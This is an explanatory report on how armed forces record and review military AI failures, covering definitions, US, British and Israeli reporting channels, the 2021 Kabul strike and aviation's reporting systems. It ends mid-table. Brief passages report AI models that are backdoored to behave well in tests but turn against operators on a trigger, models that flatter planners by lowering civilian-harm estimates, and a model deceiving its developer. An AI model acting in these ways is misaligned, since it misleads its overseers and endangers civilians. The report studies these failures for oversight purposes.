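# Incident reporting and review for military AI

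## Military AI and what counts as an incident

Incident reporting and review is what an organisation does after something goes wrong with a system it uses. Someone records the problem, investigators look for causes, and the organisation changes the system or the rules around it. Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. Armed forces now need to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means machine learning, software that draws its rules from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military AI systems from nine countries, based on public data from 2019 to 2024, and marks 14 as deployed.

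### Four kinds of system

Target recognition software sorts pictures or sensor signals into classes such as truck, missile launcher or person. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017 to get through drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Maven's algorithms pick out objects of interest, and people decide what to do about them. Such software tends to fail when the scenery differs from its training data. ARI, an American policy group, warned Congress in a 2026 paper that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly over Russia or Germany. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Both examples are illustrations, not findings from an inquiry, but the weakness is well documented. It is dangerous because a wrong label can have as high a confidence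 score as a right one.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends or ranks options, while a person decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a typical use. Analysts ask for targets in an area, and the system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (harm to nearby civilians and their property). An analyst picks a target, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the collateral damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh this option. Outdated data alone can make the system's recommendations wrong.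 If a record still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, the system can rank that building highly and underestimate the harm to civilians.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some weapons have had such functions for decades, including the Phalanx gun on warships, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, and the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar to dive on. The older ones run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why a given input led to a given shot. ARI stresses that trained models cannot be traced in this way, and that their behaviour outside familiar conditions is hard to predict. One example of failure is an armed robot on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

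Most recently, military staff have begun using large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence, answer questions about it and draft plans. According to press reports that ARI cites, US forces used Anthropic's model Claude inside the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran. A language model's answers can be skewed towards what the user wants to hear. If a planner's questions show that he wants a strike to go ahead, the model may give a lower estimate of civilian harm than the evidence supports. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include this among faults that researchers have observed in experiments, along with a bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises. It is unknown how often either occurs in a working headquarters.

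The four kinds overlap. Maven began as target recognition and now also supports decisions, and some loitering munitions switch between human-authorised and automatic attack during a mission. The label matters because it affects which rules apply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision-support systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would define the category by behaviour, to include any system that needs machine learning to function and that helps to decide, or advises on, the use of lethal force. Their definition is better for incident reporting because a wrong recommendation can kill the same people whether a person or a machine releases the weapon.

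### The vocabulary of failure

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, worked outside its approved limits or degraded a mission. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone intervened. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a vulnerability is a weakness in the system that circumstances or an enemy can turn into a failure. For example, a recognition model has a vulnerability if it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers when snow covers their markings. Using the model in a winter campaign creates a hazard. If it marks an ambulance as a troop carrier, the event is a near miss if the pilot notices in time and an incident if the pilot fires.

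Armed forces had their own terms for incidents before AI, and these terms differ. The US military uses "mishap", which the Naval Postgraduate School's *Mishap Reporting* defines as any unplanned event that results in personal injury or property damage. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 375 Chapter 16* uses "accident" for injury, ill health or death and "incident" for loss or damage to property. Under the British definitions, a drone crash that damages a parked lorry is an incident, while one that injures a soldier is an accident. "Near miss" can also include events that did some harm. In a study for the US Defense Department, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) include events with minor consequences as long as serious ones were possible.

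Misuse is the use of a system for a purpose, or in a way, that law, policy or the system's approval does not allow. It can occur even when the system performs exactly as its makers intended. For example, a unit misuses software approved for finding vehicles if it uses that software to pick out individual people for attack.

### Two definitions, and what near harm changes

Two definitions of an AI incident dominate outside the military. One comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 states. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use (including misuse) or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that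 protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

The other definition comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is enough, because the editors do not judge whether each claim is true. "Implicated" means that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system. A risk that has not yet led to an event is an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gave the example of research showing that small changes to a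 street sign can fool a vision system, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

Applied to five invented military events, the definitions sort them roughly as follows.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A strike kills a family after software misidentifies their car | AI incident | Incident |
| A pilot sees the children and refuses to fire | AI hazard | Incident (near harm) |
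| The software's own automatic check withdraws the target | AI hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident |
| A test team shows that a paint pattern fools the model | AI hazard | Issue |
| The software finds nothing all day and a unit abandons its mission | Neither, unless a listed harm follows | Outside the scope, unless serious harm follows |

If a reporting duty covers only incidents and the law uses the OECD's wording, nobody has to report the flight on which the pilot refused to fire, although it reveals the same fault as the strike that killed the family. In an early set of 100 coded records in the AI Incident Database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear, so a harm-only rule would have excluded at least 15 of them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's reporting form a severity scale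 that runs from hazard to disaster, so a near miss can be reported on the same form as a death. It leaves each country to decide whether anyone must submit the form.

The database's own rule for near harm can exclude cases that matter to armed forces. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the outcome, not when a built-in safeguard worked as designed. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot shuts itself down. However, their idea of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, and the analyst who checks a target list is there by design. Read strictly, the rule would exclude every bad target that an analyst rejects. An armed force should want to keep those cases, because a rising number of rejected targets is early evidence, available before anyone has died, that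 a model no longer fits its surroundings.

Definitions of an AI incident still differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found one group of definitions based on realised harm, including the EU AI Act's, and a broader group that includes potential harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced civilian models, falls between the two groups because most of its reportable events involve harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. US bills on military AI have their own definitions. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although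 collecting them is standard safety practice in older high-risk industries.

### Why military incidents are hard to define and detect

Civil definitions of an AI incident start from harm, but in war harm is often the purpose. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that the founders of the AI Incident Database avoided words like "accident" and "malfunction" because these leave out intended harm. Including intended harm makes sense for a fraudster's fake video, but it covers far too much in an army. If software helps an army find an enemy gun battery and the army lawfully attacks it, the attack injures people and destroys property, so it meets the letter of the OECD definition. A military definition has to add that harm counts only when it was unintended or unlawful.

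"Mishap," by contrast, is too narrow. A crew that bombs the wrong building on a bad recommendation has carried out its plan, so "unplanned event" describes the strike poorly. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) covers friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own side, in a separate enclosure that provides for both safety and legal investigations. Investigators can't classify a strike from the physical damage alone, because whether it was a success or an incident depends on what the commander knew and meant to hit.

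Enemies also try to cause failures, and they gain by hiding them because they can reuse a method that stays secret. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe three methods of attack: corrupting the data a model learns from, feeding it false sensor readings in the field, and tampering with the model so that it works normally in tests but acts against its operators when a trigger appears. Operators may be unable to tell sabotage from an honest error. Jamming adds to the problem because a weapon that has lost its communications link may keep operating with nobody watching.

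In civilian life, people harmed by a system often report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which human reports, rather than automated monitors, revealed 38.3% of incidents. A family whose house has been bombed has no comparable way to report it to the force responsible. Troops may never reach the site, and if the only record of the strike comes from the sensor that misread the target, people reviewing the same footage may repeat the mistake. A missed target leaves even less evidence, since nothing happened that anyone could photograph. Operators who have come to trust the system also check it less, so they are less likely to catch the error.

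Secrecy further reduces the information available about incidents. Sensor data, target lists and model details are often classified, so the people who could recognise a pattern across several events may not have clearance to see them. Public archives cannot fill the gap, because they depend on press coverage and volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, which held 657 incidents as of May 2024. The deployers named most often were Tesla, Facebook, Google and Amazon. These counts reflect what journalists can see and cannot be used to estimate how often military systems fail. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, even US senators had to write to the Secretary of Defense for answers.

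### The review cycle

A full incident review has eight steps. First, a person or an automated monitor detects a sign that the system did something it should not have done. Whoever notices it reports it to an office with the power to act. The unit preserves the evidence, including inputs, outputs, software version and permissions, before routine operations overwrite it. Investigators look for causes, including contributing factors that made the event more likely but were not enough to produce it alone. Engineers then try to work out what in the input or inside the model caused the output. The force fixes the problems found, whether in the data, model, interface, training, procedures or permissions. Testers repeat the earlier tests and run new ones, because a repair in one place can break something that used to work. Finally, the force shares the lessons with other units, the manufacturer and,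 where secrecy allows, allies and the public.

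## The reporting channels armed forces already have

The US military set up its main reporting channels for accidents, suspected war crimes, harm to civilians, network intrusions and official wrongdoing. None is specifically for AI, so an AI failure is recorded only when its consequences look like one of these older problems. Most of the rules use the name Department of Defense, though the department has also used the title Department of War since September 2025. In September 2026 its official index, *DoW Instructions*, still listed the instructions on mishaps, civilian harm, the inspector general's hotline and reprisals against people who complain. The 2020 version of the law-of-war directive appears in the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*.

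### Mishap reports

DoD Instruction 6055.07 covers mishaps, which are events that cause death, injury, illness or property damage that nobody intended. The unit assigns each mishap to a category (aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicle, ground or afloat) and a class. Class A is for a death, a permanent total disability or damage of at least $2 million, while Class D starts at $20,000 or a minor recordable injury. None of the categories obviously fits software that ranks targets in a headquarters.

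Deadlines depend on the kind of mishap. The service has eight hours to tell the federal workplace safety agency about the death of a civilian employee, and 24 hours to tell the Pentagon's explosives safety board about a serious explosives mishap. It must send the Pentagon a full account of any serious mishap, with causes and corrective actions, within 45 days. It has 48 hours to notify US Joint Forces Command of a friendly fire incident. The Pentagon closed that headquarters in August 2011, two months after it issued the instruction, but the 2019 amendment kept the requirement.

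An investigation follows, led where possible by someone with no stake in the result. If equipment played a part in a Class A or B mishap, the office that manages the equipment must analyse the hazards and recommend changes, especially ones that reduce human error. This is the instruction's most useful provision for AI because it involves the people who can change the software. The service then tracks each corrective action until it is complete. The Department of the Air Force implements these rules through its own instruction, which applies to all its safety events.

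Which rules apply depends partly on who the victim is. The friendly-fire rules cover US and allied troops, officials and contractors, as well as aid workers who accompany or operate with US forces. If software mislabels an allied lorry and a pilot destroys it, the regional commander must convene a legal investigation and one of the services must run a safety investigation. The friendly-fire rules do not apply if the software makes the same mistake about a local family's car. The general definition of a mishap includes injuries that military activities cause to outsiders, but after a deliberate strike on the wrong target, a unit could answer the question about intent either way.

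The Department of Defense does not count an event without harm as a mishap, but it tells units to "consider" treating one as a near miss under their own service's guidance. Each service must have a procedure for collecting events below the thresholds, but the department's instruction sets no deadline for reporting them.

### Two investigations of one event

A safety investigation is meant only to prevent future mishaps. A legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and release to the public. US forces keep the two apart because a witness who expects punishment has good reason to stay silent or hire a lawyer, and safety investigators need to know quickly what went wrong. Families and courts, however, need findings they can read and use.

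Nobody who works on the safety investigation may conduct the legal one, and full-time safety staff may not sit on a legal board. A legal investigation is required for friendly fire, for most on-duty Class A mishaps, and whenever the service expects litigation, disciplinary action or strong public interest. The Marine Corps, for example, coordinates its safety investigations with separate administrative ones under the Navy's legal manual, according to Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*. Both teams can visit the site and examine the physical evidence. If the safety team finds that a crime contributed to the mishap, it must stop, preserve the evidence and alert the authorities. The officer who convened the investigation then decides whether it continues.

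Safety privilege protects what a witness tells a safety investigator under a promise of confidentiality, as well as the investigators' own reasoning, including their findings on causes and their recommendations. Nobody may use this material to discipline a person or determine liability, and the public cannot obtain it under freedom of information law. The promise has to be explicit, and investigators may offer it only where they need it to get a frank account. They can offer it in aviation and friendly-fire cases and in mishaps involving "complex systems", a phrase broad enough to include AI.

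The protection has limits. If a witness repeats their account to the legal investigators, that second statement is unprotected. A judge in a criminal trial can order limited disclosure if the defendant needs the material for a fair hearing. Raw flight recorder data is not privileged either, though an animation that shows the investigators' analysis is. By analogy, a model's raw logs would probably be open to both teams, while an engineer's analysis of why the model chose a building, if prepared for the safety board, would stay with the board. Contractors can see privileged analysis for a stated safety purpose if they sign a confidentiality agreement, so a software company could learn what its model did wrong. The public might never find out, because the service's safety centre can release a report only after removing the identifying details. According to the instruction, this is impossible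 for some well-known events, and those reports stay closed.

### Suspected violations of the law of war

International law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, they must search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of civilians, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study of customary law, describes a broader duty to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by a state's nationals or armed forces and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. The First Additional Protocol of 1977, which binds Britain but not the United States, also requires commanders to report breaches.

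The US carries out this duty through DoD Directive 2311.01. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces it to 1974, when the Pentagon responded to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam. Under the 2020 version, an incident must be reported if there is credible information that it potentially involves a war crime or another violation of the law of war, even if the commander has not concluded that a violation took place. Troops and civilian employees report up the chain of command, or to a military lawyer, the military police or an inspector general. Contractors have reporting duties too. The commander must immediately pass the report to the higher command, and from there it goes to the Pentagon. US policy has required a thorough investigation of every reportable incident, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Law of War Manual*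 (2015).

Commands have not always kept up with the directive. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that US Africa Command was using an outdated definition of a reportable incident, so it might miss allegations. The DoD Inspector General found that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had not included law-of-war reporting in its exercises. Staff who have never practised this reporting are unlikely to recognise an AI error as a reason to file a report.

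Most AI errors would not meet the threshold. A commander who attacks civilians because of a reasonable mistake about who they are has not committed a war crime. But the law also requires feasible precautions, and what counts as reasonable depends on what the commander knew. Suppose a unit has recorded ten occasions on which its software mistook water tankers for missile launchers. If it then bombs a tanker based only on the software's identification, it will struggle to show that the mistake was reasonable. Good records of near misses therefore make a later violation easier to prove, which gives a cautious commander a reason not to keep them.

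### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city. The strike team had followed the car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous" on 1 September. Central Command admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its own investigation.

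Lloyd Austin, then Defense Secretary, ordered a review by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. Said presented his findings in November, but the full report stayed classified. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a team watching live could easily have missed the child. He recommended steps to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing among those involved in a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians before firing.

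Said left the question of discipline to commanders. In December Austin took the advice of the generals who led Central Command and Special Operations Command, and punished nobody. The finding that many small errors added up to the strike is plausible, but it meant no individual was held accountable for the ten deaths.

No public finding connects this strike to AI, but it is relevant here because a wrong identification led to it and the review's recommendations all concerned people. If software had labelled the car as a threat, Said's recommendations would have left the model unchanged. The early internal reporting was also better than the official statements suggested. In 2023, the New York Times obtained part of Central Command's inquiry and reported that analysts had raised possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. The command took nearly three weeks to admit the deaths.

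### Civilian-harm assessment

The Kabul strike helped persuade Austin that the Pentagon needed a standing system for such cases. He approved an action plan in August 2022 and Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), in December 2023. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes the plan as a set of new institutions and processes meant to reduce civilian harm and improve the results of operations.

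The US military assesses civilian harm when it receives information that one of its operations may have harmed civilians. The information can come from a pilot, an aid group or a newspaper, and nobody has to suspect a crime. The command responsible for the operation assesses whether its forces more likely than not caused the harm. It can then acknowledge the deaths, offer payments to the family and change its procedures. This channel is best suited to a strike that follows a bad recommendation from software, because it does not depend on whether the pilot meant to hit the building. However, an assessment that only establishes who died and whose bomb it was can miss the software's part in the strike.

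The offices that should do this work have shrunk. Soon after Pete Hegseth became Defense Secretary in 2025, he asked the top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme. Senior officers advised him to keep it, but he cut it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). More than 30 people were forced out, including Wes Bryant, chief of civilian-harm assessments at the programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff had almost no influence on operations and could see little of them.

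Bryant lost his job in the cuts and is not a neutral witness, but the Pentagon's own Inspector General supports much of his account. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of how the department had carried out the action plan. The department had not fully implemented any of the required measures, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Just Security quotes the evaluation as finding that the department lacked "many of the personnel and tools" to carry out the instruction. Just Security also reports that the Pentagon's policy office and the Secretary of the Army had asked Hegseth to close the Center and rescind both the plan and the instruction. Some of the failure predates Hegseth, since many of the findings match earlier research on the Biden years.

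In September 2026 the instruction was still in the official index, and Defense One had reported in August that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme. Defense One and Lawfare connect the cuts with later civilian deaths. The timing alone cannot show that the cuts caused those deaths, but a command with fewer assessors will learn less about the strikes it has already carried out.

Some critics also oppose the programme on principle. The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes* argues that the programme restrains American troops through guidance that is nominally outside the law. This objection has some force against rules for planning a strike, but much less against assessments, because they take place after the strike.

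The Department of War's June memorandum, *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), now bars staff from citing as authoritative any casualty figures that come from designated terrorist organisations or governments those organisations control. If staff have no credible figure from another source, as may happen in wars where only the local authorities count the dead, they must state that the department cannot give an assessment. The memorandum still relies on Instruction 3000.17 and covers only public communications, so a command can keep using reports from these sources as leads in its own inquiries.

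### Cyber incidents and complaints about misuse

Cyber reporting starts with a suspected attack on a network or the data in it. Network defenders sort events into numbered categories, such as intrusion, denial of service and malicious code, and report the worst within minutes or hours. Defence contractors have 72 hours from discovery to tell the Pentagon about an incident that affects protected information, and must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. No other channel has such tight rules for software. They would apply if an enemy broke into a contractor's network and corrupted a model's training data, but not if it painted its lorries to fool the model, because that is not an attack on a network or its data.

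Reports of misuse usually have to go through the inspectors general. Anyone, including contractors and members of the public, can contact the Pentagon's hotline without giving their name. The inspector general may investigate or refer the case to another office, often the inspector general of the service concerned. Federal law forbids reprisals against service members who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or regulation, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. It also protects their lawful communications with members of Congress. A service member who suffers a reprisal has one year to file a complaint. Intelligence units must also report questionable activities, meaning conduct that may break the law or the rules on intelligence work.

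A sergeant who sees his unit using vehicle-recognition software to pick out individual people can complain, and the law protects him if he does. But he first needs to know that the software is approved only for vehicles, and the approval may be in a classified file he has never seen. The hotline was also designed for reporting wrongdoing. An operator who thinks the model has simply become unreliable has nobody to accuse, and may reasonably hesitate to involve an inspector general. Civil aviation has a separate, protected channel for such reports.

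### The United Kingdom and Israel

Britain has gone further than the United States in assigning responsibility for military AI. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, sets rules for military AI from design to disposal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. This gives investigators a named person to ask about approvals and known risks.

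The Defence Safety Authority, which the ministry created in 2015, handles accidents. It regulates safety separately from the commands that run operations, and it includes an accident investigation branch. Its director general can convene a service inquiry into a serious accident, as happened after several crashes of the Army's Watchkeeper drone. The inquiry looks for causes and makes recommendations without assigning blame. The ministry publishes many of the reports with sensitive details removed, which is more than an American safety board normally releases. The service police handle suspected crimes. A commanding officer who learns of circumstances suggesting that someone under his command may have committed a serious offence must make sure that the police know as soon as is reasonably practicable.

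The British system has a similar weakness to the American one. The authority organises most of its regulators around physical activities such as flying, seafaring and handling explosives. No regulator is clearly responsible for software that recommends a target to a headquarters, unless the recommendation ends in an accident.

In Israel, a fact-finding team from outside the chain of command involved collects the evidence after an "exceptional incident". It passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. After Israeli drones killed seven workers of the aid group World Central Kitchen on 1 April 2024, the army published its main findings within four days, dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. After the Kabul strike, more than two months passed before Said presented his findings, and Austin punished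 nobody. But the aid workers' deaths had drawn protests from allied governments, and Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group, has long criticised Israel's system for delay and for rarely leading to prosecution.

### A wrong label that an operator catches

Suppose an analyst in an American headquarters is working through a ranked list of targets. The software has marked a lorry as a mobile missile launcher, with high confidence. She opens the latest drone video, sees farm workers unloading water tanks and rejects the target, so nobody fires.

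| Channel | Would it record the event? |
|---|---|
| Mishap report | No, because there was no injury or damage. The service might record a near miss if its own guidance covers such software. |
| Law-of-war report | No, because nothing suggests a violation. |
| Civilian-harm assessment | No, because no civilian came to harm. |
| Cyber incident report | Only if someone suspects tampering with the system or its data. |
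| Inspector general or hotline | Only if someone complains, for example that the unit was using the software outside its approval. |
| British safety reporting, if the unit were British | Possibly, as a near miss, if the unit treats a wrong recommendation as a safety matter. |
| Israeli fact-finding, if the unit were Israeli | Very unlikely, because there is no exceptional incident to examine. |

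The software may keep a log of the rejected target, and the analyst may mention it at the end of her shift or send the manufacturer a fault report. Whether anyone then notices a pattern depends on how long the log is kept and who reads it. If the video had arrived an hour later and the lorry had been destroyed, the incident could have led to reports through several of these channels at once. Proposals for a separate AI reporting programme are before Congress, but each service could make a much smaller change by amending its existing near-miss guidance to require operators to report dangerous recommendations they reject.

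## What aviation reporting teaches

The United States set up its voluntary aviation reporting system after a near miss that only one airline heard about. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of the reporting system that followed, there was no channel for passing United's warning to other airlines.

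### Investigation without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for investigating crashes. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Each state must set up an investigating authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and anyone else who could interfere. The convention covers only civil aircraft, so an air force can copy these rules but doesn't have to.

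The annex also covers near misses. ICAO defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and says it differs from an accident "only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kg, while the Pentagon only tells its units to "consider" treating a harmless event as a near miss.

The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured can send representatives, as can the operator's country. A country that lost citizens can send an expert to visit the site and see the facts that investigators release, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention?* If these rules applied to a missile that hit the wrong building, the victims' government would lead the inquiry, and a country at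 war would hardly agree to that.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules, enforces them and employs air traffic controllers. The separation mattered in the TWA case because the misunderstood clearance came from an FAA controller. The NTSB cannot fine an airline or order it to change anything. It publishes findings and recommendations, which the government must answer in writing, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Airlines, manufacturers and unions take part in its investigations because they know the equipment, although they also have an interest in the result. The board can also investigate accidents that involve the military, and it led the investigation after an Army helicopter and an airliner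 collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

For military AI, the closest equivalent of the FAA is the office that approved the software. An investigator who answers to that office would be examining his own superiors' decision.

Even an independent accident investigation has limits. Crews often die, and a survivor who admits an error may face severe consequences. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that investigators therefore have to reason backwards, often from incomplete facts. Incidents are far more common than accidents, and the people involved usually survive and can explain what happened.

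Annex 19 covers what airlines and regulators should do to prevent accidents. An airline must run a safety management system to look for hazards, estimate the risk from each, act on the worst and check whether the action worked. It must also assess the risks of its own changes. The latest amendment, described in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), extends these duties to companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally and strengthens the provisions on sharing safety information. It applies from 26 November 2026, as do new Annex 13 rules on remotely piloted aircraft. An army that followed Annex 19 would treat every retrained model as a change and assess its risks before use, even if the operator's screen looked the same.

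### From a pilot's report to an alert

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who notices a hazard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA has run it since April 1976. The FAA recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

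A 2023 alert in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* illustrates the process. It concerned a holding pattern (the oval course aircraft fly while they wait) at a radio beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different turn directions. The reporter's identity is not public, but suppose it was an airline pilot who turned left when the controller expected him to turn right.

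The pilot fills in an online form, which takes about half an hour. A strip on the form holds the pilot's name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are active or retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics, and NASA bars them from continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Analysts check each report for crimes and accidents, which the system excludes. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets the terms, requires NASA to send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. Both include the reporter's name. A wrong turn is neither a crime nor an accident, so this report stays confidential. An analyst may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then deletes everything that could identify him or anyone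 else in the report, returns the strip to him as a receipt without keeping a copy, and destroys the original.

If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert bulletin to whoever can fix it. For less urgent hazards, it sends a notice marked "For Your Information", as it did for Gipper. An FAA office confirmed that the charts disagreed and said it was telling the control centre in Chicago. It expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. NASA cannot order a correction itself.

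A pilot who reports gets limited protection from punishment. The FAA can still find that he broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that he is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years. He must also prove, with the returned strip, that he filed within 10 days of the violation or of the date when he knew or should have known about it. The FAA cannot use the report against him, but it can open a case based on other evidence, such as radar data. The protection still applies in such a case, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*.

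ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though the figure for February 2026 was 8,846. Most reports no longer come directly from individuals. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that airlines forward 107,100 of the roughly 126,000 reports a year from their own reporting programmes. Processing costs about $3 million a year. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. By April 2026 NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. A military version would therefore need enough expert staff to read many reports that lead to no warning.

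### Just culture and flight data

A waiver protects a pilot from punishment by the regulator, but not by his employer. Many airlines and air forces therefore adopt a just culture, a policy that protects people who report honest errors but not those who act recklessly or break the law on purpose. The idea owes much to the British psychologist James Reason. He argued that accidents happen when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up, and that an organisation needs honest reports of mistakes to find those weaknesses.

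The US Air Force has written just culture into its rules for the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a voluntary scheme that protects reporters' identities. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) quotes the definition, which protects people from punishment for actions that match their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. By that standard, an analyst who accepted a wrong label because her instructors had taught her to trust high confidence scores should not be punished. If she skipped a required second check to save time, she might be. Her commander, who may have wanted the targets faster, would probably make that decision.

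Two other features of the Air Force programme would suit AI incident reporting. The office responsible for faulty equipment or software has to answer a report in writing, so the crew learns whether anyone acted on it. The Mobility Forum also tries to correct a belief among crews that only frightening events deserve a report, since most useful reports describe brief, ordinary deviations. An analyst who rejects three bad targets in a morning may likewise consider that routine and not report it.

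Reports depend on memory and judgement, which can be wrong. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. Airlines therefore also review data from routine flights. Software searches the recordings for events such as a steep descent near the ground or a hard landing. Because the recordings don't depend on anyone choosing to file a report, analysts can calculate how often each event occurs. Reports are still useful for finding causes. If the data shows that crews keep landing too fast at one airport, for example, airlines may learn from a pilot's report that controllers there keep aircraft high until late in the approach.

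The Air Force has its own version, called Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance. The equivalent for a targeting system would be a regular check of its recommendations from ordinary days, including days when nobody complained.

### Why report counts are not error rates

Suppose an air force uses two recognition models, and crews can file a voluntary report when a model mislabels something. Crews with Model A file 12 reports in 4,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), or 0.3%. Crews with Model B file 3 in 500, or 0.6%, so Model B looks twice as bad.

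However, the rate of reports equals the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that crews report. Model A's crews may be used to its errors and report only a quarter of them, while Model B's crews may report three-quarters because the model is new and their commander has told them to watch it closely.

| | Model A | Model B |
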